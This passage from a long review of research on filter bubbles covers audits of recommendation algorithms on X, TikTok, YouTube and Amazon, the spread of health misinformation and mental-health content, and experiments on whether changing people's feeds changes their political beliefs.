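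The lean is the opposite of the one in 2024. The four accounts ran in January 2026, and Pecher and colleagues think US events at the time may have affected what was popular. The two results fit the phrase "poor reproducibility and short-term validity" in the subtitle of *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025).

### Two feeds on X

X, formerly Twitter, offers a Following feed with the newest posts from accounts the user follows, and a For You feed that ranks posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow. Comparing the two feeds for the same user gives only a rough estimate of the algorithm's contribution, because the difference between them combines the effect of ranking with the effect of the added posts.

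Morosini and colleagues made this comparison with 1,120 accounts during the 24 days from the US election of 5 November 2024. A language model operated each account in the role of one of 14 personas, which the researchers based on census data and a typology of American political groups. It could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. For each type of content, they calculated amplification:

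A = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feeds and about 18.4% of the For You feeds, a relative increase of 23.3%. Left-leaning posts fell from 6.5% to about 6.1%, which may be due to chance.

X's For You feed raised the share of right-leaning posts by 22.3% for left-leaning users and by 24.5% for right-leaning users. Left-leaning posts stayed roughly level for left-leaning users and fell by 17.0% for right-leaning users. Morosini and colleagues describe the increase for both groups as a level effect, a general tilt that has little to do with who the user is. The tilt showed left-leaning users more posts from the other side, while for right-leaning users it worked much as a filter bubble would, showing them more posts from their own side.

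Such tilts vary between platforms and periods. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* cites a 2022 study in which Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) bases the finding in its title on six personas, from far left to far right.

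Morosini and colleagues also tested whether X responds to a user's stated age, gender or location:

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, S is an attribute the platform can see, such as an age of 25 or 55, and π is how the persona behaves. Real 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds also click on different things, so comparing them directly would mix X's response to age with its response to clicks. Keeping π fixed removes the response to clicks. Averaged over all personas, none of the three attributes had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Within individual personas, significant effects were about twice as common as chance would predict, but they went in different directions. These bots isolate the effect of one profile field. Unlike bots that replay a real person's history, they can't show what a particular person would have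 seen without her own choices.

### What users would pick for themselves

The Following feed reflects only users' choice of accounts, and they might also want to choose between tweets. Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

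The ranked tweets were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than the chronological ones. They were also more hostile, by the same amount, to the reader's or the author's political opponents. Users valued the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations) but valued the political ones less (−0.18). So the algorithm amplified some material that users engaged with but said they didn't want.

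Milli and colleagues then assembled a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. It had about as much hostility towards the other side as Twitter's feed. If these users had controlled their feeds directly, they might have narrowed them politically more than Twitter did.

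The users had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected, so few of them may have been civil tweets from the other side. They could also answer only yes, no or indifferent, which produced many ties. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards a political group, the feed was much less hostile and did not contain extra material from the user's own side. The sample leaned Democratic and was fairly young, with 53% of participants between 18 and 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey.

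### Algorithm or choice

On X, whom people follow seems to affect the political content of their feeds much more than how the platform ranks posts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that 4,965 American users completed in the summer of 2023. Several hundred of them also installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their chronological and algorithmic feeds. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. Among Republicans and independents, the figures were 52.4% and 54.2%. The two groups were therefore 47 percentage points apart in the chronological feed, and the algorithm raised the conservative share by less than four points in each. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025)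 reports a similar pattern for the 2022 midterm elections, when the algorithm's effects were small compared with the differences between accounts that followed left-leaning and right-leaning networks.

Older research on other platforms also suggests that users' own choices play a large role. Milli and colleagues cite two Facebook studies, by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) and by González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), to support the view that people's preference for agreeable sources is a key reason they see so much of their own side. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the 2023 study found asymmetric ideological segregation in news exposure during the 2020 US election. Later studies of YouTube found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, whereas early audits had suggested that recommendations led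 them there. Recommendations may even lead people away from politics. Pecher and colleagues describe a large study of YouTube's short videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, in which recommendations quickly moved towards entertainment.

Search results depend on the user's wording as well as on personalisation. Someone who types "bypass traffic relief" will get different pages from a neighbour who types "bypass woodland damage", even if the engine personalises nothing. An audit that sends the same query from both accounts measures only the difference caused by personalisation. A donated search history also reflects the user's choice of wording, so it can look much more like a bubble. Gauthier and colleagues mention several studies of Google Search and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles.

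The case against the platforms starts with their influence on whom users follow. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of X's two feeds for about seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one began to follow more conservative accounts, especially activists. If they went back, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on that feed. This is an increase of 60%, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5 points). Moving people in the other direction had no comparable effect, since they kept the accounts they already followed.

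Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, so most participants' chronological feeds already included some accounts that the algorithm may have introduced. The 47-point gap therefore can't be attributed entirely to free choice. How much of it the algorithm produced over the years is unknown, because seven weeks of random assignment can't show whom participants would have followed without the algorithm since opening their accounts.

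Follow lists explain even less of the narrowing on video apps. In *PersonaAct* (2026), automated agents with personas opened new accounts on the Chinese platform Bilibili. As they kept watching, the number of different categories in each run of 50 recommended videos fell, and so did category entropy. The agents reacted to videos according to their personas, so their simulated tastes contributed, but they didn't have to follow like-minded accounts for their feeds to narrow. The same was true of the partisan accounts on TikTok, whose feeds changed after one day of viewing.

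How much users and algorithms each shape a feed probably differs by platform. On X, users' choice of accounts to follow explains most of the visible partisan difference between feeds, though some unknown part of that choice is due to earlier recommendations. On TikTok, the algorithm does most of the selecting, but it responds strongly to what a user watches, so one person's feed may fill with politics and another's with recipes.

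### The measure can reverse the answer

The experiment on X also shows how much a feed's measured narrowness depends on what one counts. Gauthier and colleagues published the share of posts from each type of account in the two feeds, from which we can calculate entropies using the formula for H.

| Measure | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative share of political posts, Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% | Wider |
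| Entropy of political leaning, Democrats | 0.30 bits | 0.45 bits | Wider |
| Entropy of account types, all users | 1.92 bits | 1.79 bits | Narrower |
| Share of posts from news organisations, all users | 26.7% | 11.3% | Narrower |
| Gap in conservative share between Democrats and the rest | 47.0 points | 44.9 points | More alike |

A reader concerned about political bubbles could cite the first two rows to argue that X's algorithm broadens what Democrats see, while one concerned about access to reporting could cite the fourth to argue that it drives out more than half of the news. The account types were activists, news organisations, entertainment, official accounts and others, and entertainment alone grew from 42.4% to 51.6%.

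Averages can also hide bubbles. The conservative share for Republicans and independents combined is close to half, but it would also be close to half if the two groups were about the same size and every Republican saw only conservative posts and every independent only liberal ones. To rule this out, one has to calculate the entropy of each person's feed before averaging.

How narrow a feed appears also depends on the baseline. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological feed and with a feed of tweets that users said they wanted. The ranked feed was more partisan than either, but it contained more tweets from the other political side than the feed of wanted tweets did.

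### Why reviews disagree

*Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, a systematic review by Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023), found evidence of filter bubbles in recommender systems. The 2016 review by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found little evidence to justify worrying about them. Personalisation became more common in the seven years between the reviews, but they also looked for different things.

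Areeb and colleagues define a filter bubble broadly, as something that isolates people from diverse opinions or materials, and treat "echo chamber" as another field's name for the same phenomenon. They also include the loss of novelty and lower sales diversity in shops. One study they discuss used a collection of German news articles about migration and found that recommenders tended to suggest articles with negative views of refugees. This is evidence about an algorithm's output, so it would support their case even if no reader had clicked on any of the articles.

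Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues asked whether pre-selected personalisation, which a website carries out, posed a problem for democracy. Evidence that it does would have to show both that personalisation narrows what people see in practice and that other sources don't make up for it. Bruns was also sceptical, but he defines a filter bubble by whether a group communicates with outsiders, regardless of whom its members are connected to. Areeb and colleagues, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, and Bruns could all examine the X experiment and keep their conclusions. Areeb and colleagues could point to the missing news, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues could point to the newspapers and broadcasters outside X, and Bruns could object that the contents of a feed don't show whom its reader communicates with.

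The German study concerns what Albert and colleagues call algorithmic exposure. When selecting papers, they left out studies that mainly examine the consequences of a filter bubble, because those studies presume that one exists instead of testing for it.

### Narrower people who become more alike

Pariser's universes were both narrow and different from one another, but feeds can become narrower while also becoming more alike. In a hypothetical example, Ann's feed has four videos on sport and four on cooking, and Ben's has four on science and four on cooking. Each feed has an entropy of 1 bit, and half of each is on a shared topic. A month later, Ann's feed has seven videos on cooking and one on sport, and Ben's has seven on cooking and one on science. Both feeds are less varied, with entropy down to 0.54 bits, while the shared part has grown from 50% to 87.5%.

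If Ann's feed had turned entirely to sport and Ben's entirely to science, the entropy of each feed would have fallen to zero and the two feeds would have had nothing in common, as in the classic filter bubble. A measure of each person's variety falls in both cases, so a second measure that compares people is needed to distinguish the cases.

Something like the first case happened to Pecher and colleagues' accounts, which started with interests as far apart as climate change and the flat-earth theory. Many ended up with feeds full of recipes. Albert and colleagues group a 2024 study by Anwar and colleagues, which tests algorithms that aim for diversity, with those that look for narrowing in users' behaviour. Under that approach, both numbers would be based on what Ann and Ben watched, so varied videos that they both skipped would not affect either number.

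Differences in what people see matter when the missing item is a warning. Suppose ten parents each read ten of the 2,000 reviews of the car seat with the jamming buckle. If they all see the same ten, picked without regard to the buckle, the chance that any of them reads one of the 20 reports is still about one in ten. If they see ten different sets, they cover 100 reviews between them, and the chance that at least one parent reads a report and can tell the others rises to nearly two in three.

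## Health and safety information in personalised feeds

In 2020, Amazon sold a Kindle book called *Miller's Review of Critical Vaccine Studies*, which offers parents a summary of 400 scientific papers. In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) classed the book as health misinformation, though a parent might take it for a neutral guide. It appeared more often than any other product under "Customers who bought this item also bought" on the vaccine-related pages they collected.

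Suppose a mother clicks on an anti-vaccine book, reads the first few pages and closes it. The recommender doesn't measure the book's accuracy. But if many people who looked at it went on to buy other anti-vaccine books, her click can raise the scores of those books for her, even if she believed none of what she read. Her next homepage may show several of them, starting a feedback loop in which further clicks can raise their scores again.

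### From a clean account to a full homepage

Juneja and Mitra followed this process in August 2020 with 40 new Amazon accounts, each run by a bot. All the accounts had the same age, gender and location. The researchers had already labelled products 1 if they promoted health misinformation, −1 if they debunked it and 0 if they did neither.

On each of seven days, a bot searched for a popular, highly rated anti-vaccine book and clicked on it. Later it saved the account's homepage, and the researchers averaged the labels of the top two products in each set of recommendations. Other bots did the same with neutral or debunking books. Some also added the book to their cart or marked its top positive review as helpful.

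For the accounts that clicked only on anti-vaccine books, the average rose to 1 by the fourth day, meaning that every homepage product the researchers checked promoted misinformation. The average stayed at 0 all week for the accounts with neutral books. For those with debunking books, it rose slightly above 0 for three days and then fell below 0.

Oddly, accounts that added anti-vaccine books to their cart saw less misinformation than accounts that only clicked on them. Juneja and Mitra infer that Amazon pushes recommendations harder when a user is interested but hasn't shown they intend to buy. A simpler explanation may be that adding a book to the cart brings up another set of recommendations, which could dilute the average.

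The homepage stayed unpersonalised when the bots searched for a book without clicking on it, followed its author, or looked it up on Google. Autocomplete suggestions hardly changed, and neither did search results sorted by customer rating, price or newest arrivals. Under the default sorting, even two identical accounts seldom got the same results, so the researchers couldn't tell personalisation from noise.

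Each combination of action and type of book had only two accounts, and the p-values are too small because the tests treated each account's seven daily homepages as separate observations. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between all and none.

Amazon also showed people vaccine misinformation regardless of their profiles. In May 2020, Juneja and Mitra ran 48 vaccine-related searches a day for 15 days without logging in. About 10.5% of the results promoted misinformation and 9% debunked it. Among the recommendations on product pages, the figures were 13% and 2%. Anyone who opened an anti-vaccine book was likely to see others like it, whatever they had clicked on before.

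### Added misinformation and missing corrections

A feed can gain misleading content without losing corrective content. Suppose a feed has 20 vaccine videos, of which two are misleading, six correct false claims and 12 do neither. Using the labels from the Amazon audit, the average is (2 − 6)/20 = −0.2. If four more misleading videos replace neutral ones, the average rises to 0 and all six corrections remain. The average also rises to 0 if neutral videos replace four of the corrections, with no increase in misinformation. Only the second change is evidence narrowing, and an audit that counted only misleading videos would miss it.

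On Amazon, accounts that clicked on neutral books were shown no debunking products among the homepage items checked. Accounts that clicked on anti-vaccine books were shown much more misinformation than the neutral accounts, but no fewer debunking products.

Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *It is just a flu*, studied how watch history affects YouTube's recommendations of pseudoscientific videos. To find out how much history an account needed, they had one watch pseudoscientific COVID-19 videos and, after each video, checked the ten recommendations beside a fixed reference video. After 22 videos, all ten had already appeared in earlier checks. To be safe, they gave each of three test accounts a history of 100 videos. One account watched science, one watched pseudoscience and one watched both.

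In December 2020, pseudoscience made up 9.8% of the unique videos on the pseudoscience account's homepage, compared with 4.4% for the mixed account, 2.4% for the science account and 1.9% for a browser with no account. In searches about the anti-vaccination movement, it made up 18% of videos for the pseudoscience account, 15% for the browser with no history and 10% for the science account. In these searches, a history of watching science seems to have lowered the share of pseudoscience slightly more than a history of watching pseudoscience raised it, but with one account of each kind this is only suggestive.

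YouTube searches for COVID-19 returned no pseudoscience to any of the accounts. Papadamou and colleagues credit this to YouTube's efforts against pandemic misinformation, which by then included a dedicated policy. For searches about the closely related anti-mask movement, 9.5% of the pseudoscience account's results were still pseudoscience.

These figures can't show whether corrective videos disappeared from anyone's feed. The people who labelled the training videos often disagreed about what counted as science, so Papadamou and colleagues put science videos, including debunking videos, in the same category as irrelevant material such as music videos. Their results would therefore look the same if irrelevant videos replaced all the science videos on a homepage.

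### Building a bubble and trying to burst it

In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) counted videos that promoted misinformation separately from those that debunked it, and tested whether a user can undo the narrowing. In March 2021 they ran ten bots on each of five topics: vaccines, the 9/11 attacks, the moon landing, the flat earth and "chemtrails", the supposed poisoning of the air by aircraft. Each bot watched 40 videos that promoted the false claims, for up to half an hour each, and then 40 that debunked them. The researchers labelled the recommendations beside the first two videos of the run and the last two of each phase.

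During the first phase, videos promoting vaccine misinformation rose from 2% to 13% of the top ten recommendations, and videos debunking it fell from 12% to 9%. The increase in promoting videos accounted for 0.11 of the 0.14 rise in the average label, and the decrease in debunking videos accounted for the other 0.03. That decrease could easily be chance, since it amounts to about six of 200 recommendations (ten bots, two videos each, ten recommendations per video). Debunking videos also fell by three percentage points for the flat earth, but rose by three for chemtrails.

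Recommendations became significantly worse for vaccines and 9/11, where the share promoting misinformation rose from 14% to 43%, but not for the other three topics. Search results showed no filter bubble, and those for the flat earth improved while the bots were watching flat-earth videos.

After the 40 debunking videos, promoting videos about vaccines had disappeared from the top ten recommendations, and debunking ones had risen to 37%. Recommendations improved significantly for every topic except the moon landing. However, recommendations beside a video depend on that video as well as on the user's history. By the end, the bots were seeing recommendations beside debunking videos, so the improvement may be weak evidence that their profiles had changed. Homepage recommendations would have been a better test, but the researchers hadn't labelled them.

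A follow-up, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022), used a classifier with 82% accuracy to label the remaining videos. Recommendations of debunking videos rose suddenly after a bot watched its first one. One video adds little to a watch history of 40, so the jump probably came mostly from the video on screen. A user might therefore have to keep watching debunking videos to keep seeing them recommended, and would first have to know that there was something to correct.

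The clearest loss of corrections in this research happened between 2019 and 2021. In 2021, Tomlein and colleagues repeated parts of a 2019 audit by Hussein, Juneja and Mitra. Bots in both audits watched videos promoting vaccine misinformation, and the table shows what YouTube then offered them.

| Vaccine topic, 2019 → 2021 | Promoting | Neutral | Debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten search results | At most 3% → at most 4% | 12% → 35% | 85% → 61% |
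| Top six recommendations | 1% → 8% | 70% → 78% | 29% → 9% |
| First recommendation only | 1% → 11% | 22% → 70% | 77% → 19% |

The share of first recommendations that debunked misinformation fell by 58 percentage points, while the share that promoted it rose by only ten. In search results, counting only misinformation would have shown almost no change. The bots had a history of watching misleading videos in both years, so personalisation doesn't explain the drop in debunking videos. Tomlein and colleagues suspect that new videos about COVID-19 changed what was available.

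### Mental health feeds in 2025 and 2026

These audits are all more than five years old, and more recent ones have mostly looked at short videos and teenagers. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) tested whether TikTok distinguishes people who want help from people who express distress. In January 2026, they created 30 accounts. On the first day, half searched for phrases such as "depression help" and half for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day for a week without liking anything or following anyone. While scrolling, the accounts differed only in how long they watched.

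For accounts that stayed an extra 25 seconds on mental health videos, such videos soon made up about 45% of the feed, or 18 a day. The share was 11–13% for accounts that skipped these videos and stayed on other ones, and 16–20% for accounts that watched everything for about seven seconds. The first day's search had little effect on how many mental health videos an account got, but it affected the mix. Among accounts that stayed on mental health videos, those that had searched for help saw more supportive than harmful videos, and those that had expressed distress saw the reverse. Both groups saw some videos about suicide and self-harm.

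This audit also counted helpful material, such as professional advice and crisis support. Skipping mental health videos reduced their number without clearly improving the balance between supportive and harmful ones, so both kinds probably became rarer. Someone who scrolls past upsetting videos may therefore be less likely to see a helpline. The counts are rough because the language model that labelled the videos often disagreed with a human on what was supportive or harmful.

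The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British charity that Ian Russell set up after his 14-year-old daughter's death, tested accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl that had already engaged with material on suicide, self-harm and depression. It judged that 96% of the videos recommended on TikTok and 97% of those on Instagram Reels were likely to be harmful. CARE's *Tik Tok and Instagram accused of targeting children* (2025) gives the sample as 242 TikToks and 300 Reels. The foundation's definition of harmful content was broad and included videos that would mainly do harm when seen in large numbers. The test shows how much of this content the platforms can recommend to an account with that history, but not how many teenagers have such accounts.

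In April and May 2026, over a third of British teenagers were still encountering high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, according to a survey by the Molly Rose Foundation (2026). The share had been similar in summer 2025, just before child-safety rules under the UK's Online Safety Act took effect. Teenagers can also come across such content through friends or searches, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations.

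Safety settings don't always help. People vs Big Tech's *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children* (June 2026) described four accounts registered to 13-year-olds that received posts promoting eating disorders and self-harm even with TikTok's Restricted Mode on.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, simulated a 13-year-old girl's YouTube account in 2024 and again in 2026. According to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026), harmful eating disorder videos fell from one in three recommendations to one in nine. The EU and the UK began enforcing new online safety laws between the two tests, but Tubefilter's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do* (2026) notes that YouTube was already acting against such videos in 2024. The comparison therefore can't show whether the laws or YouTube's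 own measures caused the fall. The figures also don't show whether videos about recovery replaced the harmful ones.

### A search that avoids the warning

The wording of a search can also steer a person away from medical advice. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) ran 84 breast cancer searches on TikTok in May 2026, using 30 new accounts. They collected 9,020 results, of which 7,199 were about cancer. Possible misinformation appeared in about 54% of the cancer-related results for queries with an alternative-medicine angle, compared with 6–7% for medical queries and 3–4% for queries seeking other patients' stories.

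Some of the alternative-medicine queries, such as "avoid biopsy breast lump", didn't ask for a remedy. A woman who types this may be frightened of the procedure, and she needs to see a video that explains why a biopsy matters. The audit doesn't show whether she would, because it didn't count videos that correct false claims separately from other videos without misinformation. The accounts opened videos during the week, so their histories may have had some influence, but the researchers varied only the wording of the queries.

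### Product-safety warnings

None of these audits measured whether personalisation hides warnings about unsafe products. Juneja and Mitra came closest because they studied a shop, Amazon, but they labelled all medicines and medical equipment neutral and didn't assess the safety of medicines. They read some reviews to decide how to label a product, but didn't compare which reviews Amazon showed to different accounts.

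Their method could be adapted to the car seat with the jamming buckle. One group of accounts would read only reviews about price and looks, and another would have no history. Researchers would record whether any of the 20 buckle reports appeared among the ten reviews each account saw. Without personalisation, about 10% of accounts would see at least one by chance. If personalisation halved that share to 5%, researchers would need roughly 435 accounts in each group, compared with two in the Amazon audit, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

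## Whether narrower exposure changes beliefs

Suppose 80% of people whose feeds mostly criticise the bypass are against it, compared with 40% of people with mixed feeds. The feeds may have changed people's minds. But people who already opposed the bypass may also have joined groups that criticise it, and their clicks may have brought them more criticism. Even a perfect record of everyone's feed couldn't separate these explanations, because people's views affect what they see as well as the other way round.

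A randomised experiment can test whether changing people's feeds changes their beliefs. If a coin toss decides whose feed changes, the two groups start with the same views on average, and any later difference comes from the change or from chance. The result applies only to the change tested, so widening people's feeds for three months can't show what ten years of narrow feeds had already done to them.

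### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Meta and a team of outside academics ran several experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. The one closest to the filter bubble theory, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), involved 23,377 American Facebook users. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, groups and Pages further down the feeds of about half of them. This included non-political posts, because a post about hunting, for example, can also remind people which political side they are on.

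Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. The share from the other side was 20.7% in the control group and 27.9% in the treated group. The share from sources in the middle differed more, at 25.6% and 35.9%, so neutral material replaced much of the like-minded content that the treated group no longer saw.

Surveys after the election measured eight attitudes, including affective polarisation (how much more people dislike the opposing party than their own), ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them, which is about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. None of 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with more extreme views,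 found a significant effect either.

The change in political content was small, though. The average treated user saw 92 like-minded posts a day, compared with 143 for the average control user. Politics made up about 7% of the median American user's feed, so the treatment may have removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Treated users also reacted to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate.

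*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion experiment over the same three months that replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on both platforms, where they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

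*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's most recent experiment. For three months, the researchers removed posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users if the posts came from sources that repeatedly published falsehoods. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%. None of the ten outcomes on either platform changed detectably, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The heaviest consumers of such content didn't change detectably either, but the estimates for them are less precise.

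### Disputes over the 2020 experiments

Facebook's ranking changed while the researchers were studying it. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures, many of them to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had reported that content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but they did not mention the measures. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the measures may account for a considerable part of that gap.

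The measures probably don't account for the whole difference between the feeds. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. Undoing a 24% cut would raise that to 78, still 22% fewer than in the chronological feed. This assumes that the measures applied throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged. The problem is milder for the experiment on like-minded sources, since both groups had ranked feeds and presumably got the same measures. That comparison is still fair, but it describes Facebook during a few unusually cautious months.

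Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the system changed during the experiment, which readers could not have known. Platforms don't preregister changes to their algorithms the way researchers preregister their plans.

In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), raises further objections to the 2026 study. The treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so the experiment left other misleading material in place, which may be most of it. For COVID-19 vaccines, Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading posts the fact-checkers never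 flagged had 46 times the total impact of those they did. The participants were also volunteers.

Critics have also questioned Meta's influence. Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains that the company helped shape the research questions and methods. Twelve of the 2026 study's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission". Nyhan and colleagues reply that the academics took no money from Meta, had the final say over the analysis and text, and filed their plans before they had the data. Meta could not block publication. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025), two of the academics reject the charge that industry partners controlled how the researchers coded variables, but agree with critics that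 companies have too much power over access to data.

These rules protect against Meta hiding an unwelcome result. They offer less protection against Meta influencing which questions are studied, and no outsider can repeat the experiments without the company's permission.

### A copy of YouTube with slanted recommendations

Researchers can avoid relying on a platform by building an imitation of it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos. The videos were about gun control in the first experiment and the minimum wage in the other three.

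In the first three experiments, participants started with an assigned video and then chose up to four more, each time from four suggestions. A balanced system suggested two videos from each side of the issue, while a slanted one suggested three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Letting people choose makes the experiment more realistic, because a video may affect its usual audience differently from people who would never have picked it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

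Liu and colleagues measured policy opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each experiment could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The slanted system rarely produced a detectable shift. In the third experiment, it made opinions more conservative by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The second experiment, on the same issue but with people from a different recruitment site, found neither shift. The system also had no detectable effect on affective polarisation.

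The slanted system didn't change people's viewing much. It raised the like-minded share of chosen videos by 12 percentage points for conservatives and six for liberals. With four choices each, this is about one extra like-minded video for every two conservatives and one for every four liberals. The slant also depended only on the last video chosen, so a conservative who picked one liberal video was then offered three more liberal videos. A real profile uses a longer record, while the suggestions here ignored participants' own viewing histories.

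The fourth experiment tested the idea that platforms radicalise people by showing them more and more extreme videos. Its 1,032 participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a sequence that became more extreme, and others watched one that stayed at the same level. The increase made no detectable difference. Moderates did move slightly towards whichever side's videos they watched, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

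### Hostile posts on X

The tone of a feed may matter as well as its political balance. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how many hostile posts people saw. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that reordered their For You feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and posts with at least four counted as hostile.

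After three days without changes, one experiment moved hostile posts down the feed for a week, and another added more of them. Each had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

After the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. Both intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments used different people. If neither treatment had any effect, the chance of two significant results in the expected directions would be less than one in a thousand.

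The effect sizes are harder to interpret, because the first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%, yet their effects were about the same size. Either the response isn't proportional to the change in exposure, or the estimates are too imprecise to show that it is. The survey took place the day after the experiment, so it is also unclear how long the effects last. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

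Milli and colleagues found something similar when they asked Twitter users about individual tweets. Tweets that the platform's algorithm chose made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents than the newest tweets did. A feed that picked the angriest posts from each side could make people more hostile without changing the balance between left and right.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

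The seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, described earlier for its effect on whom people follow, also measured opinions. It combined two experiments. In one, about half of the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one. In the other, about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one.

Switching the algorithm on made people more conservative on several current issues. Among those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all questions on policy and current events, the conservative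 shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party allegiance and affective polarisation didn't change.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. This group was three times as large as the one in which switching it on had an effect, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a significant effect.

The experiment shows that an algorithm can change opinions, but it does not prove that filter bubbles do. X's algorithm showed Democrats a more even political mix than the chronological feed did, and it showed everyone more conservative posts. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, for whom the conservative share of political posts rose by only about two percentage points. The cause may be the overall increase in conservative posts, the replacement of news organisations with activists, or more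 engaging posts.

### Why the results differ

The effects are closer in size than the headlines suggest. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 degrees, the shift of 2.11 degrees in the hostility experiment is about 0.1 standard deviations. That is similar to the effect of 0.12 standard deviations on X, and to the smallest effects that Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out on Facebook. None of the experiments found that changing people's feeds greatly changed their politics within a few weeks.

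Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people's loyalty to a party and dislike of the other one are more rigid than their views on policy or a current event. Many Americans may still have been making up their minds about the Trump investigations in 2023, whereas few can have been undecided about Trump himself by the autumn of 2020.

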